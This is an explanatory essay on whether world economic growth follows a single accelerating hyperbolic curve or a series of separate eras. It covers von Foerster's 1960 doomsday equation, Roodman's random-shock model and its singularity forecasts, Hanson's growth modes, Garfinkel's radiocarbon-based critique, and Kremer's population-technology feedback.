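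The evidence for the older examples is much thinner. Edwards (2013) claims in *Economic Revolution* that Song China (960–1279) began an economic revolution nearly a thousand years before England's, but that it was slow and did not rest on science. Greece and Rome have no wage series comparable to England's, and a single estimate of Roman income cannot show how fast incomes had grown or when they stopped growing.

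Such spells can occur in a Malthusian economy because population responds slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes in England added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade eventually doubles wages. If productivity then stops growing, population catches up and wages fall, but so slowly that most of the gain remains after a century.

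An observer in 1700 might well have taken England's growth for another temporary spell. The growth lasted partly because land became less important to production. Productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have made wages four times as high if land had stayed as important as it was before industrialisation, but 19 times as high with land as unimportant as it was by 1860, even if birth rates had never fallen.

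### From England to the world

At first, English growth had almost no direct effect on world output. England had about 6 million people in 1740, roughly 1 per cent of the world's population. Even if their average income was two or three times the world average, an extra percentage point of English growth would have added only two or three hundredths of a percentage point to world growth.

England's record also cannot rule out a very slow acceleration before 1600. The economist Michael Kremer used world population figures to argue that growth had been speeding up for many thousands of years. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate from those figures that productivity should have grown by about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Their estimate for England is zero, but its uncertainty range easily includes 0.4. At that rate, productivity would have risen by only about 15 per cent in 350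 years, too little to stand out in medieval records.

Selection is also a problem, since historians have studied England so closely partly because it industrialised first. Its growth may have drawn on ideas and trade from places with much poorer records. A rise in growth spread over two centuries could be part of one long acceleration or a gradual change from one era to another.

### Steady growth in the United States and catch-up elsewhere

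Records are much better from the late nineteenth century onwards, and they show no lasting acceleration in the United States, the leading economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Assuming this means growth per person, as it usually does, average income has risen about 19-fold. Even electricity and computers did not permanently raise the growth rate. Perhaps new technologies have little effect on it, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them; the steady average is consistent with both explanations.

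Growth in total American output has probably slowed. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If income per person grew at a constant rate, total output grew about 2 percentage points more slowly in the 2010s than in the 1820s.

The American record of steady growth also begins late. Britain was the richer country for most of the nineteenth century, and growth in its output per person had risen from 0.2 per cent a year in the early 1700s to 0.7 per cent in the early 1800s. The United States took the lead around 1900, when it was growing faster than Britain ever had as leader. Growth in the leading country therefore accelerated for a time before the well-known period of steady growth.

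World output grew fastest after the Second World War, at 4.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 in Roodman's series. Population growth contributed about 1.9 percentage points of this, and rising income per person contributed the rest.

Much of the increase in incomes came from countries that were catching up. A country behind the frontier can copy technology from others and move workers out of low-productivity farming. Germany did both while recovering from the war. In 1950, a quarter of its workers were in agriculture, and output per worker was 74 per cent of the British level. By 1973, only 7 per cent worked in agriculture, and output per worker was 14 per cent above Britain's. Japan also grew very quickly in those decades. According to Broadberry, growth in income per person in both countries then slowed to 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, the normal rate for rich countries.

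Growth in world income per person picked up again, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1973–2000 to 2.5 per cent in 2000–2019, but world population growth had slowed to 1.2 per cent by then.

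## Fitting one accelerating curve to the whole record

Because growth in a single country or decade can speed up or slow down for local reasons, some researchers have looked for one equation that describes the whole human record. The best-known early attempt is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that world population would become infinite on about that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

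### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale against hunger, disease and other dangers, so its growth rate might rise with its size. Exponential growth doesn't require such cooperation. As Roodman points out, if two separate populations each grow at 1 per cent a year, their total also grows at 1 per cent, even if they never interact.

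The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that came closest to them. The result was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect (B) of about 1. Because the exponent is close to 1, population doubles each time the number of years left halves. The equation gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, when 67 years remained, twice as many in 1993, and twice as many again in 2010. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

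The exact date was partly a joke. The calculated date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but it had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of that range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That day was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

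It is harder to say how seriously the authors meant the rest. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and defended the paper with a straight face when readers complained. MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) but could not determine whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Rocha, who discussed it with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) a tongue-in-cheek argument that the trend could not last, and that people should limit their own numbers before finite resources did.

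Demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. The forecast did well for about three decades, although one critic, Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The table compares the equation's values with the population figures in Roodman's data, in billions.

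| Year | 1960 equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

The equation gives a world population of about 205 billion for the start of 2026. The actual population that October was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

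Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", is one of several follow-ups listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. Willms calculated in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the equation at the halfway point in 1994. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

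World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, as Roodman notes. By about 1974 it was below the rate the equation implied, long before population itself fell below the curve. When Umpleby's article appeared, the equation implied growth of 2.5 per cent a year and the actual rate was about 1.7 per cent. Population stayed above the curve for so long only because it had started above it and grown unusually fast in the 1960s.

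Cohen says the equation failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, calls it a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. The equation may still have described the previous two thousand years quite well, but neither that fit nor thirty years of successful prediction showed that the trend would continue.

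### How long until the singularity

The date in 1960 came from fitting a curve, but there is a quicker way to see roughly where such dates come from. The earlier equation for hyperbolic growth was

growth rate = a × Y^B

where Y can be output or population. The growth rate is the yearly change in Y divided by Y, so the yearly change is a × Y^(1+B). Now consider Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. By the chain rule of calculus, it changes by

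−B × Y^(−B−1) × a × Y^(1+B) = −aB

a year. The powers of Y cancel, so Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years

Y = (Y₀^(−B) − aBt)^(−1/B)

Something that falls by a fixed amount each year must eventually reach zero. When the bracket does, Y becomes infinite, which happens after Y₀^(−B) ÷ (aB) years. Since the growth rate at the start is g = a × Y₀^B, this simplifies to

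years left = 1 ÷ (B × g)

For example, with B at 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent a year, the singularity is about 61 years away (1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03)). For population in 1960, with B at about 1, a wait of 67 years corresponds to growth of about 1.5 per cent a year.

The next table follows the first example. Output starts at 1.

| Years from the start | Growth rate (% a year) | Output | Output if growth stays at 3% |
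|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 55 | 32 | 76 | 5.1 |

In the first twenty years, the two paths are close enough that ordinary booms and slumps could hide the difference. Growth reaches 30 per cent only about six years before the singularity. The formula also gives a way to check a forecast as time passes. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the predicted wait is always 61 years, so the predicted date gets a year later every year, and it stays the same only if growth rises.

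### A model with random shocks

In 1993 Kremer estimated the scale effect, B, from population figures going back a million years. He compared growth between successive dates with the population at the start of each interval. His estimate of B was 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that stopped at 1960, before the worldwide fall in birth rates.

Roodman objected that this kind of regression treats chance as an error added to each interval's growth, whatever the interval's length. If larger economies grow faster, the effects of chance compound. An epidemic that kills many people also slows growth afterwards, and an early invention speeds later growth. Errors over a thousand years should therefore look quite different from errors over ten, and the intervals in the data range from nine years to 5,000.

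Roodman's solution was to include chance in the growth equation itself. In simplified form:

growth rate = a × Y^B − depreciation + random shock

Depreciation is whatever the economy loses over time, such as forgotten knowledge or worn-out tools. The shocks are continuous, and all later growth builds on their results. Roodman also hoped that adding chance would make the singularity possible rather than inevitable.

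Given output at one date, the model gives a probability for every possible level of output at the next. Roodman searched for the values of a, B, the depreciation rate and the size of the shocks that made the actual series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In tests on simulated histories where the true B was known, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's. The method is therefore more precise if the model is right, but these tests can't establish whether the model is right.

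For convenience, Roodman assumed that the size of the shocks depends on output in a particular way. This turns the equation into one that finance researchers had already solved, so the probabilities can be calculated without lengthy simulation. Roodman acknowledges that the assumption may misstate how random history was.

The preferred version uses the series of world output described earlier, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman left out earlier dates because human development before language may have followed different rules. The preferred version uses only one figure per decade after 1950, because booms and slumps in yearly data tend to reverse, which could make B look too small. The oldest figures count about a third as much as the newest because they are so uncertain.

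### What the model found

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large. The estimated depreciation rate is about 0.003 per cent a year, which is too low for buildings or machines but might be reasonable for ideas.

The model reproduces the broad shape of the record. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting from 10,000 BCE. But individual simulations vary a great deal. Of twenty that Roodman plotted, one reached a singularity by 3000 BCE, while others had not reached one by 5000 CE.

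Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated futures reach a singularity by 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Even with random shocks in the model, the chance of never reaching one is about 1 in 10^69. A simple curve that reaches a singularity in 2047 gives world output of $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its level in 2007, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

Roodman finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the arXiv preprint server in May 2026, with data that still ended in 2019. The table shows how the results change with the data.

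| Data | B | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

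Large errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the date. For the second and third rows, Roodman divided or multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7 and changed later ones by less, and the date moved by three or four years. But he moved all the early figures in the same direction, which kept the curve smooth. These runs therefore do not test whether growth rose smoothly or whether McEvedy and Jones partly assumed that it did when they estimated ancient populations.

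Recent data have more effect on the estimated date of the singularity. De Long's series gives a date that has already passed. Even in Roodman's own series, adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moves the median year from 2031 to 2047.

Oddly, the million-year version with yearly figures after 1950 also gives an economy starting in 1 million BCE a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only people in a lucky history would be around to study the question. His other explanation is that the model may leave out something important, such as the way population and income kept each other in balance for most of history.

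### Why income per person fits badly

When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, B was 0.56, almost the same as for output, but the median date for the singularity moved to 2175 because population growth has slowed so much. The similar B is unsurprising because Roodman inferred most of the income figures before 1500 from population. The fit to output therefore provides little independent evidence about how income grew then.

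The model fits income per person much worse. The estimate of B is 1.70 for the world and 0.94 for France, which Roodman used to represent the richest countries because its records go back a long way. In both cases, more than half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE reach a singularity before 6600 BCE. Income hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries, and the model can't reproduce both.

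Roodman expected the model to suit income per person less well, because a society can invest part of its output in producing more output but cannot invest average income, which is a ratio. That is a fair defence of using the equation for total output. It also means that a good fit to total output provides little evidence on whether living standards follow an accelerating curve.

### Testing the fit

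If the model is right, actual output should be spread across the range of simulated outcomes, and one high result should not make the next more likely to be high. To check this, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and compared its forecasts with actual output. Output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The four most recent observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low in the range.

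The pattern is similar when the model uses all the data. From 1960 onwards, each observation ranks lower than the one before, because growth did not speed up as much as the model predicted. Using a statistical test, Roodman found that there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of so much correlation between successive results if the model were correct. If the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel and others have argued, one might also expect a long run of high results followed by a long run of low ones.

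The formula for the time left gives a rough estimate of how far recent growth has fallen below the curve, though it ignores shocks and depreciation. In 2019, a singularity in 2047 was 28 years away. With B at 0.55, that requires growth of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. In Roodman's data, world output grew by 2.9 per cent in 2019 and by an average of 3.6 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019, about half the required rate. Even a singularity in 2063, the late end of the margin of error, would have required growth of 4.1 per cent.

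The gap has since widened. To stay on course for 2047, output would have to grow by nearly 9 per cent in 2026, whereas the IMF expected 3.1 per cent. Output would also have to be almost 70 per cent larger than in 2019, while seven years of growth at 3 per cent would add only 23 per cent. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but growth was already too slow before it.

The error arises because the model predicts growth only from the level of output. World output in 2019 was far above anything in earlier history, so the model predicted faster growth than ever before, even though growth had not risen for decades.

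The fitted curve also conflicts with evidence about research. Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman converts B into a measure of how technological progress affects later research. If the measure is zero, a given sum spent on research always adds the same amount to technology. A negative value means that each advance makes the next one harder. A B of 0.55 gives a value of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so ideas do not seem to have become harder to find over the long run.

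But American figures from 1930 to 2015, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied, give about −3. At −3, each time technology doubles, the same research spending adds only an eighth as much to it as before. If that continued, Roodman's conversion would imply a B of about 0.15. Starting from growth of 3 per cent, the singularity would then be about 220 years away instead of 61. This estimate is also rough, and it still assumes that extra output leads to extra people.

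### Growth that could end in collapse

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. When an equation reaches infinity, it has usually left out something that did not matter before. Roodman suggests that one such omission could be the time new ideas take to spread, since the equation lets each idea raise output everywhere at once. Including delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also ignores the limited supply of energy and natural resources, and the way people change their behaviour when circumstances change.

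Roodman simulated an economy with four inputs: technology, capital, people and skills. Part of each year's output goes into increasing each input. The four inputs together have increasing returns, so growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger.

Such an economy is very sensitive to where it starts. Roodman ran two simulations that differed only in their starting amounts of technology, capital and skills, by about 0.3 per cent. In the richer one, output barely grew for a long time and then shot towards infinity around 1800, because Roodman had chosen the starting values to produce that date. In the poorer one, depreciation outpaced investment and the economy never took off.

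Roodman then added natural resources that grow by 0.1 per cent a year on their own but shrink as the economy uses them. The extra resources make the economy take off about a thousand years earlier, but the takeoff uses them up much faster than they recover, and output collapses to zero.

Roodman chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, and the people in it keep depleting resources at the same rate however bad things get, so the collapse is not a forecast. But the simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not head toward infinite output, so the absurdity of that outcome isn't enough reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

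Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might speed up dramatically, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. Roodman also thinks the recent slowdown could be a pause of a century or so, since growth has slowed before and later recovered. The simulations support this reading only if extra output still leads to more of every input, which was plausible before the demographic transition but is much less so now.

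### Davidson's reasons for discounting the forecast

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, at first gave the model considerable weight but later trusted it much less. One reason is that Davidson found its median forecast for 2020 was growth of 7 per cent, while the richest economies had recently grown by about 2 per cent. Going from 2 to 7 per cent takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and so does going from 7 to 24 per cent, the kind of growth that transformative AI might bring. In the model, the world is therefore already halfway there. The half it skips is also the slower one, because in a hyperbolic model each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the last.

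Davidson tried to correct this by making the model start from lower growth. The original version gives a 50 per cent chance that annual growth reaches 30 per cent by 2043. Setting growth in 2020 at 3.5 per cent, close to the recent world average, moves that date to about 2075. Setting it at 2 per cent moves the date to 2110 or later. These corrections may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow, but they show how much the 2043 date depends on starting from faster growth than the world actually had.

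Davidson's other main objection is that the model assumes the feedback between output, population and ideas is still working. Davidson thinks falling birth rates broke that feedback and advanced AI could restore it. If so, the model can't predict when the feedback will resume.

Davidson thinks the forecast becomes relevant only once advanced AI exists, which undermines one way some people had hoped to use it. They reasoned that 30 per cent growth was likely within decades and that only AI could cause it, so advanced AI must be coming soon.

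Even then, the historical value of B might be a poor guide. A firm can copy an AI system in moments, while a person takes decades to raise and educate. Running an AI system might take more or fewer resources than supporting a person, and people might refuse to hand some kinds of work over to AI. Davidson still sees the model as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically. Davidson also thinks it may be more informative about how fast the economy could grow if population were as large as output could support.

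## Reading the record as a series of separate growth eras

World output grew faster than Roodman's curve predicts in the nineteenth century and has grown more slowly than it predicts since 1960. Some researchers take this as a reason to give up the single curve. They think the growth rate stayed roughly constant for very long periods and jumped only a few times, when people took up farming and again when they industrialised.

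### Hanson's growth modes

Historians often divide the past into foraging, farming and industry. Hanson (1998) seems to have been the first to build a formal model of world output on that division, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, and revised it in 2000. The model uses De Long's series, including its allowance for new goods, with newer population estimates for before 10,000 BCE.

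The simpler of Hanson's two versions treats world output as a sum of separate parts, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here t is time, each D is a doubling time, and each c sets a part's starting size. A fast-growing part starts too small to notice but eventually becomes larger than all the slower ones. The growth rate of the total is the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their size.

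For example, suppose one part of the economy doubles every 860 years (0.08 per cent a year) and another every 58 years (1.2 per cent a year). Total growth is 0.2 per cent a year when the faster part is a tenth of the economy and 1.1 per cent when it is nine-tenths. That shift takes about 390 years, so even in a model of separate eras, growth can speed up gradually for centuries.

Hanson's other version adds a parameter for how abruptly one era gives way to the next. The table shows the doubling times in both versions and the date when each part became the largest.

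| Era | Simple sum | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years (from 2 million BCE) | 224,000 years (from 2 million BCE) |
| Farming | 860 years (from 4700 BCE) | 909 years (from 4856 BCE) |
| Unnamed | 58 years (from 1730) | none |
| Industry | 15 years (from 1903) | 6.3 years (from 2020) |

In both versions, output grew about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the foraging era. The speedup from farming to industry is less certain, at 57 times in the simple sum and 144 times in the flexible version. Hanson prefers the flexible version because the 58-year part of the simple sum has no obvious meaning and seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

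The simple sum has an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the sum because the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbolic curve has at most three. Roodman also points out that, taken literally, the model implies that every later economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. In the model, the industrial part of the economy was still worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent in the year 1.

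Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's model predicts. The simple sum implies growth of almost 5 per cent a year today, and the flexible version almost 6 per cent, but actual growth is about 3 per cent. De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, explains only part of the difference.

### Extrapolating to the next era

Hanson forecast the next era by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones in how many times output doubles before the next jump and how much growth speeds up. This gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the flexible version, and anywhere from less than three weeks to four years in the simple sum.

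The dates for the next jump in growth vary even more. If the industrial era in the flexible version contains as many doublings as farming or foraging did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings slightly differently moves those dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also used a much older trend, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. That gives 2072 or 2120, depending on how the doublings are counted. Hanson concluded that a jump was likely within a century, if faster growth is possible at all.

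Two past jumps are too few to predict the size of the next one precisely. Even if the sizes of all such jumps come from the same probability distribution, which is a generous assumption, the chance that the third falls between the first two is only one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. The growth of brains adds another data point, but as Hanson acknowledges, brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output.

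Hanson's forecasts have also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, the next doubling time was between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson expected days, but wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson forecast a week to a month, reasoning that earlier jumps had made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. But the article assumes that output now doubles every 15 years, so those ratios give three weeks to three months.

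Hanson tested the method on data only up to 1900. The flexible version then gave almost the same doubling time for industry, but it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020, even though that change had already begun.

The number of past jumps depends on what counts as steady growth between them. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. On that assumption, there have been three jumps in the yearly gain since the Middle Ages, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that constant amounts fit better than constant percentages.

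A series of separate growth eras can still end in a singularity. Suppose that output doubles ten times in each era, and that each era's doubling time is a hundredth of the previous era's. If output doubles every 15 years now, all the eras after this one would together last about a year and a half. Hanson did not extrapolate that far, and expected growth to run into physical limits.

### Garfinkel's test of the early data

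*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examines how much evidence there is for a single curve, in which the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. That means a scale effect (B) of 1, roughly what Kremer had found. The alternative is that the growth rate rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons specific to that time.

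Both explanations predict fast growth in recent centuries, so data from those centuries can't easily distinguish them. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2 per cent a year, a regression would still show growth rising with population size, because all the largest populations in the data would be growing quickly. Garfinkel therefore thinks the most important evidence comes from before industrialisation.

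He fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. B was not clearly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, it could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to longer intervals pushed B above zero, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, in which population hardly grew. The result disappeared when he left that interval out.

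Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on these regressions either way, because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied with an argument for early acceleration. In Roodman's series, output grew 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that pace, it would have grown more than 4,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, but in the series it grew only 49-fold. Growth must therefore have been much faster after the year 1 than before it.

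However, the argument depends on the estimate for the year 1. If output then was 75 per cent higher than Roodman's figure, which is the margin of error HYDE gives for population, it only doubled between the year 1 and 1500. At that pace, output would have grown about 100-fold over the 10,000 years before the year 1, and the adjusted series would show 85-fold growth. The growth rate could therefore have been almost constant for 11,500 years. Christiano provisionally accepted that errors of this size could remove the evidence for acceleration in that period.

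### What radiocarbon dates add

Garfinkel also looked for evidence that did not depend on guesses about ancient populations. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date remains such as bones and charcoal, then count how many come from each period. If more people leave more remains, the counts show how population rose and fell. Researchers often adjust the counts because older remains are more likely to have disappeared.

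Many of the regional graphs Garfinkel saw show a short burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, which also used the share of young people among buried skeletons, shows a similar pattern, with about 720 years of growth after farming arrived and then nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. According to *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, the number of settlements in northern China rose roughly exponentially over several thousand years, with surges and declines in population along the way.

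Growth looks steadier over longer periods and larger areas. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates growth at 0.04 per cent a year worldwide for most of the past 12,000 years. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports about the same rate for Europe and the Near East, with no lasting break from the trend before farming.

This is hard to reconcile with a scale effect (B) of 1. In Roodman's data, population rose 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so with B at 1 its growth rate should also have risen 42-fold. With B at 0.55, it should have risen about eightfold, which would be easier to miss in such rough data.

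The radiocarbon evidence also fits poorly with Hanson's account. The worldwide study found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than people who were still foraging at the time. Both grew at more than a hundred times the rate Hanson gives for his foraging era. If that is right, growth did rise at some point, but farming may not have been the cause.

These studies have limits too. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, then calculated the radiocarbon record it would leave. The record showed only the long-run average. Missing the booms and crashes matters less here because the question is about long-run growth, but fitting one constant rate to thousands of years can also hide a gradual rise in the growth rate.

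Christiano doubts that the dates track population at all when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel himself gave about a one-in-three chance that the dates are almost useless for choosing between the two explanations. He also relied on published graphs and summary figures and did not analyse the dates statistically.

### The exchange with Roodman

Commenting on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that the important question was whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1, since any positive value, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to a singularity if the trend continues. He suggested that if the paper was really about B = 1, a better title would be "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?"

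Garfinkel agreed that the more important claim was that B is above zero. He had started by testing B = 1 and had not fully revised the paper. He said the radiocarbon graphs were only clear enough to help distinguish 1 from 0, so he used the population estimates to test smaller values. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1, but it includes zero and comes close to Roodman's figure. The early data therefore count against Kremer's version of the curve, but they don't show whether growth accelerated more slowly or not at all.

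Their aims also differed. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's theory that growing populations caused the Industrial Revolution, so the period before it matters most. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, so he had no reason to discard the more reliable modern figures.

Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past. But he knew of no simple theory that would produce them. He also complained that most people in the debate never specified what kind of random error their model allowed, which makes it hard to say which model fits better.

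Christiano thinks the single curve should be preferred by default because it is simpler. Even if growth sped up at random moments, people would look back and call the fastest periods revolutions. Garfinkel gives more weight to economic historians, most of whom, as far as he can tell, see the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past.

### Causes that happened once

If industrialisation was a break, some new change must explain it, and Garfinkel lists several candidates. Fossil fuels freed production from its dependence on plants and animals for energy. Organised science, which had contributed almost nothing to earlier growth, became a major source of new technology. Laws, financial institutions, and attitudes to commerce and progress also changed. Modern Korea shows how much institutions can matter, since for much of its history the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast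 as the North's.

Some of the growth before industrialisation had an even more accidental cause. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas spread through Europe and China. Farmers could grow them on land that was poor for wheat or rice, and population surged. Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution might have come much later without the Americas.

In Garfinkel's summary of the economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. More people also learned to read and calculate. Together, these conditions supported the machines and research that kept growth going in the nineteenth century.

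Explanations like this fit the fact that industrialisation began in one small country. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but historians think its technology hardly progressed at the time. That is surprising if more people reliably produce more ideas. Christiano considers it less of a problem, because a delay of a few centuries is well within the random variation in a model like Roodman's.

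Christiano also objects that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, since the causes would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, partly because some led to others, though he admits that such accounts are never fully satisfying. Coal, for example, came too late to explain the rise in world growth between 1500 and 1800.

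We can't use any of these causes to predict when growth will jump again. Crops from the Americas could spread to the rest of the world only once, and the spread of coal doesn't indicate when another energy source or invention might have a similar effect. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that the gains from any single innovation eventually run out. Tractors, for example, raise output only until every farm that can use one has one.

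Hanson suggested that the timing could follow a rule, with a faster kind of growth becoming possible only once the world economy reaches a certain size or density. But each new kind of growth could have its own threshold, so knowing the two already passed is not enough to predict the next.

### What follows for another acceleration

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, and says the truth might be a mixture of gradual acceleration and distinct eras. If growth turned out to have come in separate eras, he would consider the case for explosive growth this century somewhat weaker, but still good. He accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess but sees no strong reason for the eras to follow a regular pattern.

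The choice between the two readings matters most for what to expect if nothing unusual happens. If growth follows a single accelerating curve, faster growth is the default and the steady growth of recent decades needs explaining, whereas if there were separate eras, steady growth is normal and another jump would need a new cause. Garfinkel thinks the two past jumps make another likelier than not, but his estimate leaves open whether it would come in 20 years or 2,000. Even Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record and looks mainly to current technology for signs of what comes next.

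## Why growth may have accelerated and then steadied

The theory Garfinkel set out to test attributes the whole acceleration to a single feedback between population and technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built it from two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until people have barely enough to live on, and the economist Simon Kuznets had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

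### How more people could mean faster growth

Kremer starts with the relationship between crowding and income that Bouscasse and colleagues used for English wages. With a fixed amount of land, it is

income per person = A ÷ P^s

A is technology, P is population, and s determines how much crowding matters. The English estimate of s was 0.70, but Kremer thought even one third was generous.

The next assumption, from Malthus, is that population grows until income is back at subsistence. If technology doubles, P^s must therefore double too. When s is one third, that takes eight times as many people, because the cube root of eight is two. Population's growth rate is 1 ÷ s times technology's, or three times in this case.

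The last step is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, because ideas are non-rival. If each invention improves technology by the same percentage on average, then

growth rate of A = g × P

where g is the inventiveness of each person. Since population grows 1/s times as fast as technology,

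growth rate of population = (g ÷ s) × P

Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.01 per cent a year. If s is one third, population grows by 0.03 per cent a year. Once there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.02 per cent a year and population grows by 0.06 per cent. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect (B) of 1.

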